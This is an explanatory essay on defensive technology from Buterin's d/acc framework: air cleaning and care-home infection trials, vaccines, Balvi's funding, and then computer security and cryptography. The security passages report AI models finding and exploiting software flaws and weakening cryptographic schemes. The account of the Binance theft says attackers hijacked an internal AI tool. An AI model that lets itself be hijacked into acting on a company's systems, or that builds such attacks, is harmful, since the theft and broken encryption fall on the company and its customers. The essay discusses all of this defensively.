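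Suppose one infectious student spends six hours in a classroom of 180 cubic meters, where everyone breathes half a cubic meter of air an hour. Published estimates for flu range from about 15 to 500 quanta an hour, so 50 is plausible for a flu-like disease, and 1,000 can represent a much more contagious one. An *air change* replaces a volume of air equal to the room's.

| Clean air | Risk at 50 quanta an hour | Risk at 1,000 quanta an hour |
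|---|---|---|
| 3 air changes an hour | 24% | 99.6% |
| 6 air changes an hour | 13% | 94% |
| 24 air changes an hour | 3% | 50% |

Doubling the clean air almost halves the risk from the flu-like disease. It makes little difference for the more contagious one, because everyone still breathes in several infectious doses over the day. Halving that risk takes eight times as much clean air. Extra clean air helps more on shorter visits, but a disease with a reproduction number of 18 is probably closer to the last column, so halving its spread would take far more than a small improvement in ventilation.

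The equation also assumes that the air is perfectly mixed, as *Preventing Airborne Disease Transmission* points out, so it gives a person sitting face to face with the patient the same risk as someone in the far corner. But people who are close together breathe in each other's breath before it has spread out. In the World Health Organization's terms, set out in *An integrated airborne transmission risk assessment model for respiratory viruses*, *short-range* airborne transmission happens within the stream of someone's breath, and *long-range* transmission happens through the air of the room. Droplets can also land directly on another person's face.

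A filter in the corner of a room does almost nothing to stop short-range transmission, because one person's breath reaches another before it reaches the filter. Ultraviolet lamps that shine through the whole room act on the breath along the way, but only for a moment. Even with a lamp equivalent to 184 air changes an hour, a microbe stays infectious for about 20 seconds on average, so if the breath takes two seconds to reach the other person, the lamp disables only about a tenth of the microbes on the way.

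How much cleaning indoor air reduces transmission depends on the place. *Transmission of respiratory infectious diseases based on real close contact behavior* attributes 78.2% of transmission in an emergency room to the short-range route and 20.3% to the long-range one. Raising ventilation from one air change an hour to six reduced the long-range risk by 36.9%, or only about 7% of the total risk. The study assumed that the patient was the source and that staff stayed close throughout, so it is nearly the worst case for air cleaning. By contrast, *The relative contribution of close-proximity contacts, shared classroom exposure*, which tracked infections, distances between students and air quality in a Swiss school, concluded that contaminated classroom air was the dominant risk, although close contact also contributed.

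Cleaning a room's air can prevent only the transmission that travels through it, so it can halve a disease's reproduction number only if at least half of all transmission happens that way. This could be true of a disease that spreads mostly in classrooms and offices, but is less likely for one that spreads mostly between people who live together or care for one another.

### From test rooms to care homes

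The best laboratory results come from *far-UVC*, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of around 222 nanometers. Conventional germicidal lamps can burn skin and eyes, so installers keep the light above people's heads or inside closed units. Far-UVC barely penetrates living cells, so the lamps can shine into occupied rooms.

In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022) tested five ceiling lamps in a sealed room of 32 cubic meters with three air changes an hour and a constant source of airborne bacteria. At a brightness based on international exposure guidelines, the lamps reduced the live bacteria in the air by 92%, equivalent to 35 more air changes an hour. At a higher level based on an American limit, they reduced it by 98.4%, equivalent to 184 more. Eadie and colleagues calculated that a portable filter would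 add about 6 to 15 air changes an hour in the same room.

Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024), in *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, tested far-UVC lamps in a room where people were working. Staff at Columbia University clean mouse cages there, and the used bedding releases a mouse virus that is harmless to humans into the air. The researchers switched four lamps on and off in alternate weeks over four months, and found 99.8% less infectious virus in the air when the lamps were on. The room's air was poorly mixed, and their estimate of the equivalent air changes ranges from 1,480 to 14,800 depending on how they correct for this. They could not fully explain why the lamps worked so much better than small-scale tests had predicted.

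Neither experiment measured whether anyone fell ill, and the recent trials that did are much less encouraging. The largest, *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 91 English care homes either to receive HEPA filters in bedrooms and communal rooms or to carry on as usual. Staff recorded the symptoms of 1,158 residents every day. Residents in homes with filters had 0.99 respiratory infections each per winter, against 1.04 in the other homes. After adjustment, the ratio of the two rates was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.33).

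The staff did use the filters, which ran on a median of 97% of days. But the bedroom units ran on their quietest setting and cleaned only 60 cubic meters of air an hour, far below the 200 to 500 that Eadie and colleagues take as typical of portable units. Hay and colleagues doubt that residents and managers would have accepted more powerful machines, because they wanted ones that were quiet and did not chill the room. Hay and colleagues also suggest that most infections may have spread at close range. Almost all residents had single rooms, so the person most likely to infect someone in a bedroom was a carer leaning over the bed.

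The confidence interval includes useful benefits, such as a 25% reduction in infections, but rules out a halving from this number of filters. Buterin's argument needs a halving, though he was imagining much cleaner air than these homes had. A smaller trial, *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care*, put filters in the rooms of 135 residents for part of the study. With the filters, 25% of residents had an infection, compared with 34% without them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

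Trials of ultraviolet light have had similar results. For *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (2025), Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues installed conventional units in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian homes. They divided each home into two zones and alternated which zone had its lamps on, over seven cycles in about two years. There were 227 infections with the lamps on and 248 with them off, a ratio of 0.91, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.09. A later analysis of the trend over all 110 weeks found a statistically significant reduction of 12.2% in weekly infections. The researchers added that analysis after the pandemic forced them to extend the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but both suggest that the lamps reduced infections by about a tenth.

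Only one of these care-home studies reports a dramatic benefit, and it is the weakest study. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, compared ten Danish care homes without lamps to one with far-UVC lamps in its common rooms and another with them in both common rooms and bedrooms. Hospital-treated infections were 88% lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms. They were 31% lower in the home with more lamps, a difference that could easily have been chance. The homes were not assigned at random, and with only one home in each lamp group, the study cannot separate the effect of the lamps from other differences between the homes. At least one author is affiliated with the company that made the lamps. The paper describes its results as preliminary.

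*Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes the plan for a stronger test, a French trial in 12 nursing homes. The researchers installed 848 units in the homes' communal areas. All the units look the same and are switched on, but a hidden filter blocks the ultraviolet light in some, so neither staff nor residents can tell which homes have working ones. The homes then swap between working and filtered units for a second winter, which was scheduled to end in April 2026.

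Older studies of conventional lamps found larger effects. Eadie and colleagues cite a 1942 study in which measles and mumps spread less among children in classrooms with germicidal lamps near the ceiling. They also cite an experiment in which tuberculosis patients infected 35% of guinea pigs without the lamps and 9.5% with them, a reduction of more than 70%. Tuberculosis spreads almost entirely through the air, so it is easier to prevent this way than the mix of infections in a care home.

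The care home trials may have been disappointing partly because they treated one building, or part of one, at a time. A resident of a home with clean air can still catch an infection from a nurse who caught it on a bus. If every bus, school and office had clean air as well, fewer infections would reach the home. Reductions in transmission also compound, so a 10% reduction at every step cuts the number of cases by about 65% after ten steps. A small effect in a care home is therefore compatible with a large one across a country, but an effect that small is far from enough to cut a reproduction number from 18 to 9.

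### Price, noise and slow adoption

Few buildings had adopted air filters by 2026. Only five of the 91 English care homes in the trial had been using any before it began. Hay and colleagues estimate that, over five years, 15 filters would cost each home about £10,275, and equipping every care home in England would cost up to £154 million.

Lamps may be the better purchase for larger rooms. Damon Binder had argued that filters were cheaper, but Kaufman (2026) pointed out in *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* that Binder had priced a $2,500 lamp when a $500 one existed. Kaufman calculated that in a room of 30 square meters, the $500 lamp and the cheapest filter both cost $53 over five years for each equivalent air change an hour. In a hall of 240 square meters, the lamp costs $230 and the filter $848, because light travels further in a bigger room. He also noted that people unplug loud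 filters, while lamps are silent. Binder accepted the cheaper lamp but thought Kaufman might be exaggerating how much filters lose at lower speeds. Kaufman's figures for lamps come from simulation software, so they are uncertain in the same way as the laboratory results.

Far-UVC has a regulatory problem too. *Exploring far-UVC* says that no single regulator is responsible for the technology, so no company wants to pay for the expensive trials that cautious institutions expect. Studies so far are reassuring about skin and eyes, but *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?*, a summary of research by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, still lists long-run safety, cost and real-world effectiveness as uncertain. It recommends supporting several kinds of germicidal light instead of relying on one.

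### Masks and rapid tests

Masks catch particles before one person's breath reaches another, which cleaning a room's air mostly cannot do. During the first year of Covid, a randomized trial in 600 villages in Bangladesh gave out free masks in some of them and promoted their use heavily. The share of people wearing masks properly rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by a blood test fell by about 9%. The effect on someone who wore a good mask all the time was presumably larger, since most people in the villages with free masks still didn't wear them properly. By 2026 masks were cheap and widely available, but few people wore them. In the English care homes, the extra Covid precautions other than vaccination had mostly ended by the third winter of the trial there.

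Rapid tests help people decide when to take precautions. The usual home test for COVID-19 detects viral proteins on a swab in less than half an hour. It misses some infections, especially early ones, but works best when people carry a lot of virus and are most likely to pass it on. In a 2021 trial in 201 English schools and colleges, half let students who had been near a case keep attending if they tested negative each day, while the other half sent them home for ten days. Daily testing kept students in class, and infection rates were similar in the two groups, though this does not show that testing reduces transmission.

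Buterin imagines a pocket tester in 2042 that can recognize a virus sequenced the day before, from a single breath or 15 minutes of room air. In January 2020, researchers published a laboratory test for Covid within days of the first sequence, but people waited most of the year for tests they could use at home. A device that recognizes genetic sequences might close that gap with a software update, as he imagines, if it can detect the few virus particles in a room's air.

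### Vaccines that people can make nearby and take themselves

Buterin wants a vaccine pipeline that goes from sequencing a virus to producing doses within days. He prefers nasal vaccines because they don't need a specialist to give them, and because an immune response in the lining of the nose may stop a virus where it enters. By contrast, the first Covid vaccines mainly reduced illness and did less to prevent transmission. He hopes simpler ingredients will let "every village" have a machine to make doses, instead of relying on two or three factories.

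Needle-free vaccines already exist. Americans have been able to get a nasal flu vaccine since 2003, and in 2024 the FDA allowed people to give it to themselves. India and China approved nasal or inhaled Covid vaccines in 2022, based mainly on the immune responses they produced rather than on large trials showing that they blocked transmission. That year, a nasal version of Oxford University's Covid vaccine produced weak and inconsistent immune responses in an early trial. Such vaccines could plausibly stop an airborne epidemic, but there is not yet good evidence that they would.

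Testing a new vaccine and supplying it now take longer than designing it. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the first volunteer received a dose in March, but American regulators did not authorize it until December. Most of that time went into trials, and supplying everyone took longer still. Machines that make vaccines locally would help with supply, but not with finding out whether a new vaccine is safe. Regulators may be able to shorten trials by approving a general method in advance and then requiring less testing of new versions, as they do for the yearly flu vaccine.

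### CryptoRelief and Balvi

Buterin became involved in this field through Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency named after a dog breed. Its creators sent him about half of all the coins for publicity, according to Unchained. In 2021 he destroyed 90% of his coins, worth more than $6 billion on paper, and gave the rest to CryptoRelief, a fund that the Indian entrepreneur Sandeep Nailwal had started that April to help with India's Covid emergency. Buterin expected the price to collapse and thought the fund might raise $25 million at most, but it raised about $470 million.

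CryptoRelief could not sensibly spend that much in an emergency, so it sent $100 million back to Buterin. He used the money to co-found Balvi, and announced in *Vitalik creates $100M org to fund covid science and relief* that it would back riskier projects with larger potential rewards. In 2023 Balvi received another $100 million, with $90 million from CryptoRelief and $10 million from Buterin. CryptoRelief therefore kept about $280 million of the original sum, which fits Buterin's statement that it spent over half of the money itself, on the emergency and on India's medical research facilities.

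Balvi has funded almost every step described above, usually on condition that the results are open source. It has supported EPIWATCH, which searches public data for signs of outbreaks, as well as cheap molecular tests, more comfortable masks, air filtration, ultraviolet light and research on long Covid. It has also funded vaccine work by PopVax, an Indian company, and RaDVaC, a group of scientists who published a recipe for a nasal Covid vaccine in 2020 and took the vaccine themselves. Balvi is an example of a protective program that needed only one willing backer.

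The effect of the money is harder to judge. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that it had sped up the field by "quite a bit", especially the understanding of long Covid, but he is judging his own fund. In his 2025 essay, he reported progress on open-source vaccines but acknowledged that the leading vaccine projects were still proprietary. None of the care-home trials suggests that Balvi's money has prevented many infections yet, though research grants often take longer than this to produce results.

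The sums are also small for the task. Balvi's $200 million is about what it would cost to put filters in England's care homes alone for five years. Buterin thinks at most $5 billion of government money would get the most neglected technologies ready. Governments say they are concerned about biological risks, which regularly top the UK's National Risk Register, according to the government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) progress report. But Buterin argues that public interest in Covid ended around the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and that the useful work stalled along with the unpopular restrictions.

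### Putting the steps together

Buterin estimated in the interview that filters or ultraviolet light could cut the reproduction number of his imagined plague from 18 to "nine or even less" without anyone changing their behavior. If 60% of people then acted on their test results, as in the 2042 scenario, and neither caught nor passed on the disease, the number would fall to 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, and the epidemic would still grow quickly. Bringing it down to 1 would require fully protecting about 89% of people (1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89).

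The same measures would end an outbreak of a less contagious disease. If each infected person would otherwise infect 3 others on average, clean air halves that number to 1.5, and it falls to 0.6 if 60% of people also follow the advice. The last column of the table is based on the more cautious assumption that people who follow the advice are only half as likely to catch the disease and half as likely to pass it on.

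| Starting number | After clean air halves it | 60% of people fully protected | Share needed to reach 1 | 60% of people partly protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9 | 3.6 | 89% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 60% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 33% | 0.8 |

All of these figures assume that air cleaning halves transmission. It did better than that against tuberculosis in the guinea pig experiment, but none of the randomized care home trials found a reduction near one-half for ordinary respiratory infections. With the possible one-tenth reduction in the care home trials, a disease's reproduction number would fall from 3 to 2.7, and fully protecting 60% of people would leave it at 1.08, just above the threshold. Buterin describes the 2042 disease as perhaps five times worse than Covid would have been twenty years earlier. If he means that it spreads five times more easily, air cleaning would have to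 prevent about five-sixths of transmission, which is more than it did even in the tuberculosis experiment. If he means that it kills more people, these measures could be enough to stop its spread.

These measures are useful even if they only slow an epidemic. Suppose the disease starts with one case, each round of infections takes ten days, and few people are immune. New infections would reach a million per round after about 48 days with a reproduction number of 18, 63 days with 9, and 108 days with 3.6. Slowing the epidemic by two months would matter a great deal if a vaccine took 100 days, and very little if it took a year. In the window model, clean air and masks lower the yearly risk while people wait for the defense that closes the window.

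### Defenses that need no mandates

Sewage monitoring and air cleaning suit d/acc well because they require no action from ordinary people. Someone who enters a building with clean air benefits whether or not they believe in it. Buterin compares the project to the way cities stopped cholera with clean water, in a statement in The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics*. The comparison is apt, but public authorities built much of the clean water system with taxes and legal powers. When an office landlord pays for air-cleaning lamps, most of the benefit goes to tenants and the people they would have infected. Widespread clean air may therefore need building rules or subsidies, which are much less intrusive than stay-at-home orders but still have to be imposed by someone.

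Masks, tests and staying home depend on individual choices. In the Bangladeshi trial, mask-wearing reached 42% after a lot of free masks and encouragement, well short of 60%. Buterin's protocol is less demanding because it applies only when a device detects the virus, but people who lose wages by staying home have a reason to ignore the result. Sick pay might persuade more of them to stay home than another reminder would.

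People would also cooperate more against a deadlier disease. Buterin said in the interview that if Covid had killed 45% of the people it infected, everyone would have agreed to close things down at once, and that it was politically difficult because it was only moderately dangerous. So 89% cooperation is not absurd for his plague, even without orders. A voluntary system would struggle most with a disease serious enough to kill millions but mild enough that most people expect to be fine.

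### How an attacker could adapt

Filters, masks and ultraviolet light can work before anyone has identified the disease, while tests and vaccines have to be designed for a known pathogen and can lose their effect when it changes. Natural evolution alone weakened the Covid vaccines and defeated several antibody drugs. Filters, masks and ultraviolet light are harder for a pathogen to evade, but cleaning the air would do little against a disease that spreads mainly by touch or close contact. This is a good reason to fund several kinds of defense even if one looks cheapest.

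Anyone with enough fake accounts can trick detection systems that rely on public data, such as social media posts, into reporting an outbreak that isn't happening. A few false alarms could teach people to ignore the next warning. Sewage samples are harder to fake at scale, so it would make sense to treat social media signals as a reason to investigate and to wait for laboratory evidence before warning a city.

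Epidemics do favor the defender in one respect, because incomplete protection can still stop them. A hacker may need only one unfixed flaw, but a contagious disease needs a steady supply of people to infect. When the reproduction number is 0.6, each introduced case leads to an average of 2.5 cases in total, counting the first, so an attacker would gain little from contagion.

That calculation uses an average, but protection is rarely spread evenly. Measles still breaks out in communities where few people are vaccinated, even in countries where nearly everyone else is. Clean air could leave similar gaps. A commenter replying to Kaufman calculated that even the cheaper lamp costs about nine times Nigeria's monthly minimum wage. Kaufman suggested a filter instead, which would also remove dust, but conceded that someone on that wage couldn't afford it either.

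## Defending computers and cryptography

Software protections are cheaper to spread than air filters. Someone has to buy a filter or lamp for each room, but a company that fixes its program can send the fix to every customer for almost nothing. Attackers also benefit from shared software, since a method that opens one computer usually opens others running the same program. Buterin concedes that computer security is in a bad state. He is hopeful because anyone who could break into people's cryptocurrency wallets could anonymously take hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of that money has stayed there for over a decade.

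### How the main defenses work

*Sandboxing* limits what an attacker can do after getting in. The computer runs each program in a compartment, or sandbox, with access only to what it needs, so a malicious web page that takes over a browser tab still can't read the owner's documents. To reach them, the attacker also needs a flaw in the sandbox. If the chance of an attacker having a usable flaw is 10% for the browser and, independently, 10% for the sandbox, the chance of having both is 1%. Buterin thinks people became safer when they moved from installed programs to ones that run in a browser. He also likes Qubes OS, an operating system that lets people keep banking and casual browsing in separate compartments.

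*Secure hardware* protects the secret keys that prove who someone is. A separate chip in a phone stores the keys and uses them on request, but never sends them to the main processor. Malicious software that controls the phone may get the chip to approve something, but it can't copy the keys and use them elsewhere later. Physical security keys also protect against most fake login pages, because each one works only with a website where its owner registered it.

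*Memory-safe code* removes a class of security flaws. Older languages such as C let a program write past the end of the space it has set aside, and an attacker can exploit this to replace the program's instructions with their own. Languages such as Rust reject most code that could do this, or stop the program before it happens. Microsoft and Google have each attributed about 70% of their serious flaws to memory mistakes. After Google began writing new parts of Android in memory-safe languages, the share of Android's vulnerabilities that came from memory mistakes fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, although most of the old code was still there. These languages don't prevent other kinds of mistakes, such as forgetting to check a password.

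In *formal verification*, a programmer writes an exact description of what a program should do, called the specification, and then a proof that the code meets it for every possible input. A small, separate program checks each step of the proof. Testing can't cover every input, because even a program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Researchers in Australia finished its proof in 2009, after about 20 person-years of work on roughly 8,700 lines of code. Engineers later put seL4 in an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers control of one of the helicopter's less important computer systems. The hackers could not get from there to the flight controls.

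Twenty person-years is far too much work for most software, but AI systems have become good at writing proofs that a computer can check. In Buterin's 2042 scenario, people's AI assistants check such proofs before sharing health data, so nobody has to take the software maker's word. The remaining difficulty is getting the specification right. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a machine-checked proof depends heavily on the theorem's wording, and that checking the wording often takes a human expert. For example, a payment program proven never to lose money could still pay the wrong person if the specification leaves out who may approve a payment.

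### Proving citizenship without giving a name

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The standard illustration is a ring-shaped cave with a locked door at the back. Peggy wants to show Victor that she has the key without letting him see it. She walks in by the left or the right path while he looks away, and he then calls out which path she should come back by. With the key she can always do this, but without it she succeeds only if she happened to choose the path he names, which is half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance that someone without the key would have succeeded every time is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, and Victor still knows nothing about the key. Modern versions replace the rounds with a single short message that anyone can check.

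In Buterin's example, a phone reads the chip in a modern passport, which holds the owner's details and a digital signature that only the government should be able to produce. The phone then creates a proof of the statement "I have details that this country's government signed". A website can check the proof to confirm that the visitor holds a passport from that country, without receiving the name or number in it.

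To stop one person from opening a thousand accounts, the phone also combines the passport data with the website's name to produce a code. A passport always gives the same code on one website but a different code on another, so a website can recognize repeat visitors, but two websites cannot link their users by comparing codes. If the code depends only on data that the government also has, the government could calculate every citizen's code and identify the users. Designers can prevent this by adding a secret that only the passport's owner knows, but they then need a way to stop people from using several secrets.

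These proofs are already in use, and in 2025 Buterin listed government identity documents among their successes. They fit d/acc better than almost any other tool, because they let a website keep out fake accounts without a company collecting everyone's identity papers. But they rely on the government's signature, so someone who could forge it could invent citizens, and the proofs about them would pass every check.

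### Why defenders may lose first and win later

Defenders can read their own source code, while attackers often have only the finished product, and one fix can protect every user. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defenders to gain a further advantage once both sides search heavily for vulnerabilities.

These advantages depend on people installing the repairs. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked computers around the world, including many in English hospitals, about two months after Microsoft released a repair for the flaw it used. Hospitals often run equipment that is too old to receive repairs, or that staff cannot switch off for long. A published repair also draws attackers' attention to the flaw, so people who delay may be worse off than before.

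Verizon, an American telecommunications company, reported in 2024 that organizations took about 55 days to repair half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, after a repair became available. Mass scanning for such flaws typically began within five days. If organizations repair a constant fraction of the remaining flaws each day, about 94% are still open on the fifth day (0.5^(5/55) ≈ 0.94). Halving the repair time to 27.5 days would only reduce this to 88%, while repairing half of the remaining flaws every day would reduce it to 3%. Modest improvements in repair speed therefore achieve little, and defenders need repairs that install automatically.

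Buterin suggests making the owner or operator of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to do catastrophic harm. This would give everyone with a large computer system a reason to secure it, without requiring regulators to guess which AI models are dangerous. The smallest organizations might struggle to pay the damages, since a hospital, for example, may already be unable to afford new equipment.

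### What AI systems have found and repaired

The best controlled test of automated defense is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. In the final in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that found and repaired flaws in large open-source programs without human help. The organizers had planted flaws to score the results. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers hadn't known about, and wrote repairs for 11. On average, each task cost about $152 and each repair took about 45 minutes to produce.

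These are good results at a low price, but the totals combine seven systems. The winner, Team Atlanta, found 43 of the planted flaws and repaired 31. A defender using only its system would have missed 11 flaws that at least one rival found. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than ones that experts have overlooked for years.

Tests on real software in 2026 showed that the balance between finding flaws and exploiting them can change quickly. Early in the year, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 searched the Firefox browser for two weeks and found 22 flaws, 14 of which the browser's maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. Mozilla fixed most of them in its next release. Anthropic then had the model try to turn flaws into working attacks. It succeeded in only two cases after several hundred attempts, and only because the researchers had removed protections such as the browser's sandbox. Anthropic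 concluded that defenders had an advantage because finding flaws cost much less than exploiting them.

The advantage shrank within weeks. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working attacks when the researchers repeated the Firefox test. It had also found thousands of serious flaws in other software, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its developers' care about security. According to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the model could find and exploit flaws on its own in almost every piece of software.

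At the time of the April announcement, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired. That figure makes defenders look slower than they are, because many of the flaws had just been discovered and software maintainers need time to check each report. But it shows that the delay now comes from human checking, which false reports slow further.

By late August, more than 100 companies were warning that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported that the companies' letter also called this period a "defenders' window" because AI was giving defenders new ways to fix old weaknesses. Several signatories sell the tools they were recommending, but the warning fits the test results.

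The following week, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In the company's 2025 safety framework, that level meant roughly that a model could develop new attacks on many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI at first gave only trusted testers access to the model's strongest abilities.

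### The Binance theft

Good code does not protect a company if attackers get in through its staff or tools. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

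According to this account, the attackers exploited people and a trusted assistant, and no proof about the wallet software would have prevented that. An internal AI tool can read messages and act on a company's systems, which makes it both useful and worth hijacking. Sandboxing still helps if the company treats the tool as untrusted and gives it access only to what a task requires. A company can also require several people to approve any large transfer.

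Requiring several people to approve a transfer can also fail. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, another exchange that required several approvals. They broke into a developer's computer at the company that supplied the approval software and changed what the approvers saw, so everyone signed a transfer that looked routine. To catch the change, the approvers would have needed a way to check the transaction without relying on the same screen.

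A supporter of d/acc could say that the underlying mistake was keeping so much money in one place. Buterin recommends wallets that individuals control, with *social recovery*, which lets a group of friends or institutions chosen by the owner restore access if the owner loses the key. A thief would then have to rob people one at a time. But exchanges exist partly because many customers don't want to look after their own keys, and AI may make it easy to deceive thousands of people at once.

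### What encryption depends on

Most of the tools in this section need cryptography, which protects messages in transit and lets a computer check that a software patch came from the real manufacturer. *Public-key* cryptography is especially important because it lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes some searching. RSA, one of the main systems, uses numbers of about 600 digits, and there is no known way for ordinary computers to factor them in a reasonable time. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most web connections, relies on a different hard problem.

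Public-key encryption relies on certain math problems being hard to solve. Nobody has proved that they are, but cryptographers trust them because many clever people have failed to solve them. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (September 2026), Pimpale warned that AI-powered mathematics might break the assumption that these problems are hard.

The threat of quantum computers had already started a replacement program. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. No such machine exists yet, but NIST, the American standards agency, published the first *post-quantum* standards in 2024. These rely on other problems, mostly involving regular grids of points called lattices, that researchers believe quantum computers cannot solve quickly. The American government planned to finish the switch by 2035.

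AI began helping to test the new designs in July 2026. Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. This took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The model also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the standard way to encrypt data once both sides share a key. The shortened version has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten or more. Neither result affected any system in use.

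This was a success for defense, because cryptographers learned of the weakness before anyone depended on HAWK. In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, Green said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was still choosing its new codes. He added that this would not hold if AI undermined all of the hard problems.

### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

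Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had also been talking privately to the American government since the summer. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies told officials that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The officials included some from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because it feared that China might steal it.

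The public learned of this in a confusing way. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some lattice problems, the family of problems behind the new standards. The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser explained that the attack would need a quantum computer and resources "of astronomical proportions" (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser, 2026).

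Two days later, the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography already in use, although these were not "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told the owners of classified systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and eight large technology companies endorsed the guidance.

The government did not say which systems had the weaknesses, so experts guessed. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their statements. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were both affected. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce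 Schneier had heard from a source that one widely used curve was "broken", and added that cryptographers use the word in their own sense. None of this has official confirmation.

Cryptographers consider a system broken once someone finds a method of attack that is clearly faster than its designers intended, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. Breaking a typical elliptic curve should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. The table shows how long different numbers of steps would take an attacker whose computers do a billion billion steps a second. The lower two rows are illustrations, since the companies have not published the real figure.

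| Steps needed | Time to break one key |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ (as designed) | about 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | about 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | about two weeks |

A curve that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps to break would be technically broken but still safe in practice. But the exponent would have fallen more than halfway to 80, and further discoveries might lower it the rest of the way. This would be consistent with officials denying any immediate threat while telling people to hurry.

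In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed, and they did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them to the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both planned to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedules.

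The statement did not mention a pause. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had agreed to one, but *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Reuters report on 7 December that all three had paused the work. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and to limit what commercial AI users could do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

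### What this means for a strategy built on cryptography

In some ways the episode went as well as a supporter of d/acc could hope. Defenders found the weaknesses, apparently before any attacker did, and the replacement was ready. Cryptographers had designed the new standards to resist quantum computers, but the standards also protect against a threat that arrived sooner. This is a good argument for building defenses early, even when no one knows when or exactly how an attack will come.

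The replacement protects only the people who switch to it, and it can't protect messages already sent under the old system. In its notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. By the mathematician Michele Mosca's rule, data is at risk if the years it must stay secret plus the years needed to switch exceed the years until someone can break the old system. Suppose medical records must stay secret for 10 years, a hospital needs six years to switch, and a practical attack is 12 years away. That adds up to 16 years, which is more than 12, so an eavesdropper could read records sent after year two, and before the switch, while they still had to be secret. If the hospital switched within a year, none would be at risk.

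Soghoian worries that a rushed upgrade would cost much more than a planned one and take important systems offline. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, suggests that a longer-term lesson is to judge readiness by *agility*, the ability to replace one algorithm with another quickly. Organizations that can do this won't need to predict correctly which mathematics will last.

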